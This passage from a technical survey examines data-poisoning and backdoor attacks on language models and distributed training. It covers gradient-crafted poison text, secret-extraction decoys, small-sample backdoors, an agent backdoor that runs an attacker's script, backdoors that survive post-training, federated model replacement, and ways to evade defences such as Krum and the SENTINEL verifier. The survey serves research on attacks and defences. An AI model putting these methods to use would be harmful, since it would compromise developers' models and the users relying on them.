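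Nightshade could harm training even when most of the dataset is clean, because in a small update its pictures can make up half of the examples for a concept. A loss that discounts outliers is then unlikely to discount these pictures, since they are too common to be outliers.

The cleaning experiments used perturbations from real tools, which is a harder test than using off-topic pictures. But the tools' makers had not optimised those versions against noisy upscaling or LightShed. Glaze 2.1 comes closest to an adaptive response, but its developers made it quickly, as a short-term adjustment.

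Work on classifiers suggests how much adaptation can matter. The original DiffPure paper reported that a purified classifier correctly labeled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Liu and Wei cite later evaluations that used better gradients through the purifier and found an accuracy of about 46%. Accuracy fell to 16.8% when another team controlled for the purifier's randomness.

A poisoner would not get the full benefit of that last step, because the trainer draws the purifier's noise after the picture is online. The perturbation would have to work on average over many draws, and still work despite the random noise of diffusion training. That is harder than attacking a purifier whose noise is known, but AdvDM already averages over random draws when it optimises a perturbation, so an attacker could in principle include a known purifier in the same calculation.

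## Experiments in which language models train on text crafted with gradients

Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be adjusted by the tiny amounts used to perturb images. Researchers have still found ways to craft poisoned text with gradients, but the changes are visible, unlike those in an invisibly perturbed photograph.

### From gradients to tokens

Attackers of text models compute gradients for each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. But an embedding adjusted using its gradient almost never matches that of any token, and attackers can publish only tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 5, and a poisoned passage would work best with 0.4. The closest token is at 0, where the effect could be much weaker or even the opposite. Attackers also cannot try every passage, because a vocabulary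 of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{1201}$ passages of 256 tokens.

Research on concealed poison text goes back to *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), by Wallace, Zhao, Feng and Singh. Later attackers have dealt with the gap between embeddings and tokens in different ways. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, let the embeddings move freely and replace each one with the nearest token at the end. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, optimise probabilities instead. Each position in the passage gets a probability $\pi_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the average embedding

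$$\tilde{e}_i = \sum_{v} \pi_{i,v}\, E(v),$$

where $E(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$. In the toy vocabulary, a 60% chance of the token at 0 and a 40% chance of the token at 1 gives 0.4. The attacker can change these probabilities smoothly, and draws real tokens from them once the search is over. During the search, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise so that the mixtures resemble draws of single tokens.

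Both groups use their search for gradient matching, the method described in the section on proofs.

### Secret responses that are absent from the data

Bouaziz and colleagues present their method as a way to find out whether a company has trained a model on a publisher's text. The publisher invents a secret prompt and a secret response, each a sequence of random tokens, and computes the gradient that would teach a model to produce the response after the prompt. It then crafts passages with similar gradients and scatters them through its dataset. The secret sequence itself never appears in the dataset, although the sample passage in the paper repeats several of its words.

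The researchers pre-trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely tokens. A random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of passing, or about 0.04%. The probability that four one-token responses all pass by luck is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. With longer responses and the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by luck fell below $10^{-55}$.

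A probability that small leaves almost no doubt that the model trained on the poison. The model may still be unlikely to write the secret response, because a token can be among the top 20 and have little chance of being chosen. This is enough for a publisher looking for evidence, but a saboteur who wants to control a model's output needs the response to be likely.

Matching gradients seems to matter. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried passages that placed paired tokens from the secret prompt and response among random tokens. On the 360-million-parameter model, this simpler poison reached a probability of $10^{-4}$ at best, compared with $10^{-14}$ for the optimised passages. Writing the secret directly into the training data worked best, but a company can block a model from repeating its training data word for word.

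Poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. This is only modest evidence that the poison did no harm, since models this small scored near chance on some of the benchmarks, poisoned or not. For example, all the models scored about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers.

The attacker needs a surrogate, and a large one helps. When the victim had 135 million parameters, poison from a surrogate of the same size gave a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, while poison from the 1.4-billion-parameter surrogate gave about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. An outsider attacking a commercial model would instead have a surrogate much smaller than the victim. The surrogates in the experiments had also trained on more text than the victims, and both used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues note that the poison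 might not transfer to a model with a different tokenizer.

The method's weak point is that the crafted passages are hard to conceal. They read as jumbles of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier labelled them all low quality. In the main experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues inserted the passages directly into the training data, so none had to pass such a filter.

### Making a model memorise an unseen record

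Al Mamun and colleagues try to make a model reveal private data that the attacker has never seen. For example, a company's training data might include a form with a person's name and identity number. The attacker knows the form's wording but not the number, and wants the finished model to supply the number.

An attacker who controls the training code can do this with decoys, which are copies of the form with random numbers. The altered code lowers the loss on ordinary data as usual but raises it on the decoys:

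$$\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\,\in\,\text{ordinary data}} L(\theta, y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{s'\,\in\,\text{decoys}} L(\theta, s' \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the text of the form, $s'$ is a false number and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. Without the attack, a model can reach a fairly low loss by learning that some nine-digit number belongs in the space. The decoys raise the loss for that general answer, so the model has to memorise the true number to keep the loss on the real form low.

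Someone who can only supply data can't put a minus sign in front of the loss. Plain decoys would teach the model to write the decoy numbers. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore place an optimised string of tokens $q$ before the form, chosen so that ordinary training on the altered decoy has the effect of gradient ascent on the unaltered one:

$$\min_{q}\; 1 - \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, s' \mid q, x),\; -\nabla_\theta L(\theta, s' \mid x)\bigr).$$

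As an illustration, a model with one parameter $u$ could give a decoy number a score of $u$ after the plain form and $-u$ after the form with the added string. Training on the altered decoy raises $-u$ and so lowers $u$. This makes the decoy number less likely after the plain form, even though the trainer's data presents it as the correct answer. In a real network, an added string can reverse the effect of only some of the parameters, so the match is partial.

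They tested the data-only attack by fine-tuning nine language models, the newest from 2024, on data containing 100 invented secrets. The table shows how many of the secrets ended up above a given probability in five of these models. If a secret has a probability of 0.1, an attacker who samples ten answers has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.5, two answers give a 75% chance.

| Model | Clean data, above 0.1 | Poisoned data, above 0.1 | Poisoned data, above 0.3 | Poisoned data, above 0.5 |
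|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 2% | 92% | 68% | 54% |
| OPT (250 million) | 10% | 100% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 15% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Several language models reached 100% under this version of the attack, so the paper's headline figure of "up to 86%" can't be the maximum. The figure is close to the average of all nine models at the 0.3 threshold. On three models that answer questions about pictures, the attack pushed 83% to 90% of secrets above 0.5.

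The poisoned data greatly increased leakage in these experiments, but it is unclear how much the optimised string contributed, because Al Mamun and colleagues compare the attack with clean training and not with decoys that carry a random string. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, and each model went through the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation far more than the single pass common in large pre-training runs. In a test with one secret, increasing the amount of poison tenfold from the best setting weakened the attack. The researchers attribute this to the loss on the decoys becoming too high relative to the loss on the secret.

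The attack was more reliable when the attacker had control over the training process. An attacker who could change the loss pushed 99% or 100% of secrets above 0.5 in all nine language models. In federated learning, one dishonest participant in ten achieved 83% to 100% on the others' secrets. Multi-Krum, one of the robust aggregation rules from the section on proofs, kept accepting the attacker's updates and discarded honest ones. Another defence, which looks for updates with an unusual direction, rejected only the attacker.

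### Loss queries under DP-SGD

Al Mamun and colleagues then tested the version of the attack that changes the loss against DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single example can change a model. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and its most likely answer was never the secret at any noise level.

However, an attacker who can obtain a model's loss on chosen text can also look for memorised numbers, because the loss on a memorised number is much lower than the loss on numbers that differ from it by a digit or two. Al Mamun and colleagues ranked candidate numbers by this gap. The true number came first in some of the poisoned models, but never made the top 100 in models trained without the attack.

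They conclude that the method gets around differential privacy, but their results don't support this. The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on a number $\varepsilon$. Roughly, removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Validation loss of the poisoned model | Best group that included the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
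| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite (more noise) | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| Infinite (less noise) | 1.90 | First place |
| Infinite (least noise) | 0.71 | First place |

The secret ranked first only when $\varepsilon$ was infinite, a setting with no privacy guarantee to break. Even $\varepsilon = 500$ allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{217}$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the secret's gap was smaller than the average decoy's, so an attacker learns little from a place in the top 100. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the finished model, including a ranking by loss, and it holds even if an attacker wrote all the other records.

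Adding enough noise for even a weak privacy guarantee left this model with a validation loss of 4.81, compared with 0.71 at the lowest noise level. A developer who reduces the noise until the model works well may still describe the training as private, and may not see any secrets in the model's output, even though the secrets can still be inferred from its loss.

### How much plain poison a backdoor needs

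An attacker can often create a backdoor without using gradients. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, wrote documents that each began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these, 36 trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The other 36, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

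In this experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This fits the first section's toy model with a trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the attack's success.

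How the poisoned examples were arranged had a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples, but they didn't test this directly.

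Optimised poison does not clearly require fewer tokens than unoptimised poison. The 250 unoptimised documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues limited poison to 0.005% of the training data, or 500,000 tokens in their 10-billion-token run, and got a weaker effect on a much smaller model. The comparison is rough because the goals differ, and no experiment described here planted the same behaviour with both kinds of poison.

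### Whether poison survives later training

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 address this question, and their results at first seem to conflict.

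Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Success fell to nearly zero when the next stage of training used unpoisoned human preferences between pairs of answers. This happened both with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly, and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

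Poisoning both stages brought the backdoor back. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate with DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%. The poisoning percentages refer to different datasets, so this isn't quite a comparison of equal amounts of poison. With PPO, neither kind of poison achieved much alone, but together they worked on the larger models, though not on the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

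Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Their two-stage tests can't establish this, because the second set of poisoned data was present throughout preference training and may have preserved the backdoor. In a more informative three-stage test, a clean DPO stage came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not return. Testing one stage at a time can still mislead a developer, since two attacks that each look harmless can succeed together.

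Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that did survive later training. They pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. For this later stage they used only clean data, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. When the trigger was present, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker.

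The most effective poison was ordinary prose, written to resemble technical notes or forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked far less well. The triggers were either a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, or a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target's machines. The table gives success rates for the prose documents after all the clean training, where success means that the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

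| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts the best of 32 attempts, so it overstates how reliably the attack works on any one attempt. If every prompt and attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. Even that rate is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

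The two studies' results probably differ because their clean data taught different things. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, which their preference data discouraged, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' later training contradicted the false technical rule. At 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.0% before DPO, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

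This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The 250-document result therefore doesn't extend to every kind of behaviour. An attacker may still be able to reach a rate of 0.1%, because Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a typical open dataset.

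### What optimisation adds and what it costs

The clearest advantage of optimised poison is that the target can be absent from the data. A developer who searches the data for a suspicious response won't find it, and can't stop the model from giving it by blocking text copied from the training set. Souly and colleagues point out that such attacks make it harder to rule out backdoors by filtering data. The attacker in Al Mamun and colleagues' work has an even stronger reason to optimise, because the attacker doesn't know the target number and so can't write a document containing it.

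But an absent target doesn't make the poison hard to detect. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers use "stealthiness" for several different properties, and they distinguish detecting poisoned data from detecting a poisoned model. The secret-response passages are easy to spot in the training data, although the model trained on them is hard to recognize as poisoned. Prose that states a false rule reveals the rule to anyone who reads it, but it looks like normal text, so a quality filter is unlikely to reject it. Other plain poison, such as the documents that ended in random tokens, might fail a quality check too.

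Optimising the poison also restricts the attacker to a particular kind of victim model. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer, and Al Mamun and colleagues match the victim's architecture. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about how the developer will train the model, including its tokenizer and architecture.

The difference would probably widen if a developer had another model paraphrase web pages before training on them. A false rule in plain prose could keep its meaning, but a jumble of tokens works only through the exact gradient those tokens produce, and a paraphrase would replace most of them. Neither Bouaziz and colleagues nor Al Mamun and colleagues tested this.

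An attacker could respond by making the search favour fluent text, and Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make their passages harder to detect. Requiring fluency would leave fewer passages to choose from, and the best of them might match the target gradient less closely. The CIFAR-10 pictures built to imitate malicious gradients similarly did less damage when they had to stay close to real pictures.

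## Experiments with false gradients in training shared among many machines

An attacker who takes part in shared training can send false gradients directly, without searching for words or pictures that produce them. The early experiments on text planted backdoors in small networks that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. Later ones attacked a chatbot's safety training, as well as networks so large that each machine holds only a few layers.

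### Replacing the whole model in one round

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model $G$ to a few participants. Each of them trains it on their own data, which gives a local model $L_i$, and sends back the difference $L_i - G$. If $m$ participants take part and the server averages their differences, the new model is

$$G' = G + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G).$$

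Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how one participant can use this formula to replace the model. The attacker trains a copy $X$ that works normally but contains a backdoor, then sends $m(X - G)$ instead of $X - G$. The server divides by $m$, which cancels the multiplication, so the new model is $X$ plus $1/m$ times the sum of the honest differences. Late in training those differences largely cancel each other, so the new model is very close to $X$.

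With 100 participants, an attacker who wants to raise a parameter by 0.01 sends a change of 1. Attackers who don't know what factor to multiply by can increase it each round until the backdoor works in the model they receive. A similar calculation in the section on proofs lets a single worker set the average, but here the attacker doesn't need to know what the others will send.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters. They treated 83,293 Reddit users as participants and picked 100 of them per round. The backdoor made the model finish a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose, such as a brand name. To train this behaviour, the attacker put the sentence at the end of ordinary passages and computed the loss only on the last word, which left the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

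A single attacker who scaled up the update raised the backdoor's accuracy to nearly 100% in one round without affecting ordinary predictions. An attacker who used the same kind of poisoned data without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor. The scaled attack could also plant ten backdoors at once, each at least 90% accurate. When attackers could take part repeatedly, about eight were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Poisoned data alone required far more attackers. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

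The formula does not depend on what the model generates, so an image generator trained by plain averaging has the same weakness. It is harder to predict how long a backdoor would last in an image generator. In the word predictor, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings, and participants change only the embeddings of words they have used. A backdoor tied to an unusual sentence therefore lasted longer than one tied to a common phrase.

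### Parameters that honest updates leave alone

After the attacker leaves, the server keeps training, and honest updates gradually erase the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) slows this by training the backdoor in parameters that honest updates tend to change little. A small number of entries account for most of an honest gradient's length, so the attacker finds the largest entries in the previous round's combined update and leaves those parameters unchanged while training the backdoor. Excluding a small percentage of the parameters works best, because excluding too many makes the backdoor hard to learn.

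In the first section's toy model, only the attacker's example affected the parameter $v$. A real network has no such parameter, but this method picks out the parameters that come closest.

An ordinary backdoor in a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker stopped, while one planted with Neurotoxin stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. When the trigger was a single common word, which honest participants use all the time, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds without Neurotoxin and 122 with it. In a test with 100 devices per round, the attacker sent 150 of the 300,000 updates, and the backdoor lasted 56 rounds without Neurotoxin and 154 with it.

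The server in these experiments limited the length of every update, so the attack didn't depend on sending very large updates. When the server also added a little noise, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, while the ordinary one lasted 13 instead of 17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise weakens Neurotoxin more because honest updates otherwise barely disturb the parameters it uses. Another defence applies only the largest entries of the combined update, which excludes most of the changes Neurotoxin makes. This defence weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

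These results come from models that are tiny by current standards. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing federated backdoors, still includes next-word prediction and measures success on the last word of a trigger sentence. Controlling that word is a much narrower goal than changing how a chatbot responds to a whole class of requests.

### Honest updates that look like attacks

In many federated systems the server can't see individual updates, so it may miss even one multiplied by 100, which should otherwise be easy to notice. Updates reveal a good deal about the data behind them, so designers use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result. This protects participants' privacy but also prevents the server from using Krum or the median, which both require the separate updates.

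Even a server that can see every update has trouble, because people with different data send very different ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this by adding a second term to the attacker's loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}.$$

The first term rewards accuracy on both ordinary text and the backdoor. The second penalises whatever the server's detector measures, such as distance from the current model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the detector measures only the update's length, the attacker can drop the second term and scale the update up to the maximum length the server accepts.

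Krum made the attack easier because it selects an update with close neighbours, and the honest updates were widely scattered. An attacker who controls several participants can have them all submit the same backdoored model, very close to the current one, and Krum is likely to select it. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, a tiny fraction of attackers was enough for this to happen with high probability. The attackers didn't have to scale their update, because Krum doesn't average the selected update with the others.

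The median resists scaling, but it made the model less accurate. Without any attack, a word predictor trained with the median got 16.2% of words right, compared with 19.3% for one trained with averaging. When every update was clipped and noise was added, some backdoors still worked if attackers made up 5% of a round's participants, and settings strict enough to stop them greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

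An organisation that holds all the data can make honest updates more alike by giving machines overlapping portions of it, as Li and colleagues do in the scheme described in the section on proofs. Suppose four portions have gradients 1, 2, 3 and 10. If four machines each send one of these, a robust rule may discard the 10 as an attack. If each machine instead averages two neighbouring portions, with the last paired with the first, the server receives 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 5.5. The mean is still 4, but the range falls from 9 to 5. Each machine does twice as much work.

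### Training a chatbot not to refuse

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied participants who jointly fine-tune a chatbot on requests and answers. Three of the ten participants were attackers, who trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They took these pairs from a public dataset or had another language model write them. The attackers did not forge or scale their updates, so this is data poisoning inside federated learning.

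The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023. Training took 100 rounds, and each round used three participants picked at random. For the results in the table, the honest participants trained on real conversations between people and chatbots, and a separate language model judged how many answers to harmful requests were safe.

| Training | Safe answers, public attack data | Safe answers, generated attack data |
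|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| Attack, median | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Attack, Krum | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| Attack, averaging, then repair with existing examples | 44.2% | 34.3% |
| Attack, averaging, then repair with examples from another model | 84.2% | 83.1% |
| Attack, averaging, then repair with the chatbot's own examples | 72.9% | 72.7% |

Ye and colleagues tested six existing defences, and none raised this measure by more than 5.4 percentage points in the main tests. Gains reached 15 points on a cruder test that checked for standard refusal phrases, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 4 points.

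Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Honest participants and attackers both teach the model to answer requests in detail, but the attackers use harmful requests. When participants drew on five different datasets, honest and malicious updates were not clearly separated, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest participants. The federated attacker in the previous section was probably easier to detect because honest training wouldn't raise the loss on decoys.

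The set-up also put the aggregation rules at a disadvantage. The server received only three updates per round, too few for Krum's proof to cover even one attacker. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three updates would have come from attackers, and no rule that trusts the majority can work then. Increasing the number of participants to 50 or 100, with the same share of attackers, didn't make Krum effective.

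In the repair proposed by Ye and colleagues, the server fine-tunes the combined model after the last round, without trying to identify attackers. This takes 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. With examples from another model, the repaired chatbot was safer than one that nobody had attacked, since the unattacked chatbot had learned only a moderate tendency to refuse from the honest conversations. The repaired chatbot's helpfulness score stayed about the same (4.23, compared with 4.19 without an attack). The chatbot's own examples worked less well and lowered that score to 3.73 when the attackers used public data.

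The repair worked against an attack that taught the model the direct opposite of what the repair examples taught. The attackers used no trigger, so the harmful requests in the repair data drew out the same behaviour that the safety test measured. A backdoor might survive the repair if the server's examples didn't include its trigger, just as a backdoor in the previous section survived clean training. Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

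### When each machine holds only some layers

In the experiments so far, every participant trained a whole model or a small module attached to one. Volunteers with ordinary hardware can't do this with a model of many billions of parameters. In pipeline parallelism, each machine needs to hold only one stage, a group of the model's layers. It sends an activation gradient back to the previous stage, which shows how the loss would change if that stage's activations changed.

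Suppose three machines in a chain each multiply their input by one parameter, and the parameters are 2, 1 and 3. An input of 1 gives an output of 6. If that is the right answer and the loss is half the squared error, all the gradients are zero. Now the middle machine sends $-2$ instead of 2, so the last machine outputs $-6$, an error of $-12$. The last machine correctly computes a gradient of $(-12) \times (-2) = 24$ for its own parameter and sends back $-12 \times 3 = -36$. The middle machine passes this on, and the first machine gets a gradient of $-36$. Both honest machines follow the procedure correctly but change parameters that were already right.

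Large projects often run several copies of the pipeline at once, so several machines hold the same layers. The system can combine the parameter gradients from these copies using a robust rule, but it can't do the same with activations. Each copy processes different text, so averaging the activations would destroy the information that the next stage needs.

One remedy is to have two machines do the same work and compare the results. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Of 320 machines, 160 would train the model and the other 160 would repeat their calculations. Dolatabadi and colleagues credit this method with perfect detection but didn't test it, and training would run at half speed. A mismatch would show only that one of the two machines is wrong, not which one. Checking a random sample of the calculations would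 take less computation, but some attacks can do serious damage within a few steps.

### Comparing signals with a running average

SENTINEL places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages. All activations and activation gradients pass through them. A verifier doesn't repeat any of the training work but compares each signal with an average of earlier ones. For activations, it updates this average at step $t$ by

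$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t,$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean of the activations from all copies of a stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9 for activations and to 0.8 for activation gradients. If the average for one entry is 1.0 and the new mean is 1.2, a $\beta$ of 0.9 gives 1.02. The average follows gradual changes as the model learns, while a sudden false signal barely moves it. The verifier also leaves out signals that it has flagged.

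The verifier needed the running average to identify attackers reliably in a test where they sent old activations instead of current ones. When it compared signals only with the mean of the current step, just 23% of the machines it flagged were attackers, and the model's final loss was 6.25. With the running average, it identified the attackers without error, and the final loss was 3.83.

The verifier measures the difference between a signal and the average in four ways:

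- the mean absolute difference between entries
- the squared distance after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of entries with opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which uses random projections to compare how the values are distributed

Honest distances vary between stages and over time, so the verifier sets its limits from recent history. It takes the median $q_2$ and the quartiles $q_1$ and $q_3$ of the distances over the last 100 steps, and flags a distance $\Gamma$ if

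$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

With quartiles of 0.9 and 1.1, a median of 1.0 and a $k$ of 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 0.7 or less and 1.3 or more. It adjusts $k$ to keep the false alarm rate near a target, for example below 1%. Crossing the limit on any of the four measures counts as a violation.

A machine is excluded after five violations, or immediately if its distance is 100 times over the limit. After 100 clean steps in a row, the verifier removes one violation from a machine's record, so honest machines can recover from occasional odd results. If more than half of a stage's machines cross the limit together, the verifier treats this as a change in the training itself and flags none of them.

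False activations also make the output of later, honest machines look suspicious, as in the example with three machines. When a verifier flags a machine, it therefore warns the verifiers later in the pipeline, which then don't penalize their machines for anomalies in that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the contaminated gradients with their stored averages. The other copies of the pipeline still provide useful gradients, so training can continue.

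### Attacks that SENTINEL caught and missed

The main experiments trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight machines each. Two machines in each stage were attackers, but only a quarter of all attackers were active at the same time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the first 1,000 were a warm-up without attacks.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of accused machines that were attackers, with recall, the share of attackers that the verifier found. It is 100% only if precision and recall are both 100%. "Hidden noise" in the table is adapted from Baruch and colleagues' hidden deviation, described in the section on proofs.

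| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Hidden noise in activations | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Hidden noise in gradients | 88.4% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
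| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Random sign changes in gradients, 1% chance per entry | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Hidden noise did far more damage when added to activations than when added to gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that activations have much larger values, and that changing them affects all later layers in the forward pass and every layer in the backward pass. False activation gradients affect only earlier layers.

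The paper claims F1 scores above 90%, which holds for many of the attacks but not all. When three of every eight machines were attackers and they mixed several methods, scores on three datasets ranged from 86.7% to 89.5%, though the final loss stayed within about 0.01 of the loss without an attack. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters trained on 176 machines, the score was 79.6%. The verifiers found 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

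Some individual attacks were much harder to detect at larger scale. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every attacker who added random noise to activations. It caught every attacker who sent old activations, but five of every eight machines it flagged were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings much for these runs. They also tested SENTINEL in SWARM, a system that sends data to whichever machine is free. SENTINEL kept training stable there on 128 cloud machines under a mixture of attacks.

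Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the attacks that raised the loss most were the ones SENTINEL caught most often. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that undetected attacks have little effect. The effect is small compared with that of attacks that wreck the model, but random sign changes in gradients still raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means the probability that the model gives to the correct next token is typically about 16% lower. Longer training might make up some of the difference, but it would cost more.

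Reversed gradients probably escape because honest ones vary around an average close to zero. If the average is 0, the signals $+1$ and $-1$ are equally far from it, even though they push training in opposite directions. This also limits what the paper's theory can show. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of a perturbation, $\gamma$ the share of attackers at a stage, $\tau$ the detection limit, and $\Lambda$ the greatest rate at which the distance measure can change. The proof shows that an attacker stays undetected if

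$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\tau}{\Lambda(1+\gamma)}.$$

Dolatabadi and colleagues use this as an upper limit on undetected tampering and conclude that the resulting error is proportional to $\tau$. But the inequality only identifies perturbations small enough to escape detection. It doesn't show that the verifier catches all larger ones, and the verifier missed the reversed gradients, which were a large change.

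The researchers also tried an attacker who knew about SENTINEL, kept a similar running average and sent signals that drifted from it in a chosen direction. The verifiers caught all such attackers, but the attack was not subtle, since it raised the loss to 7.78 without SENTINEL. A patient attacker might drift less, or reverse gradients, which already worked without any adaptation.

### Trusted verifiers and honest majorities

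SENTINEL needs a central operator whom everyone trusts, even if strangers do most of the computation. The operator runs the verifiers, supplies honest machines for the warm-up, and ensures that honest machines run the first and last layers, because those machines handle the text and compute the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this is affordable. They estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour on a commercial cloud service, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage of a 4-billion-parameter model.

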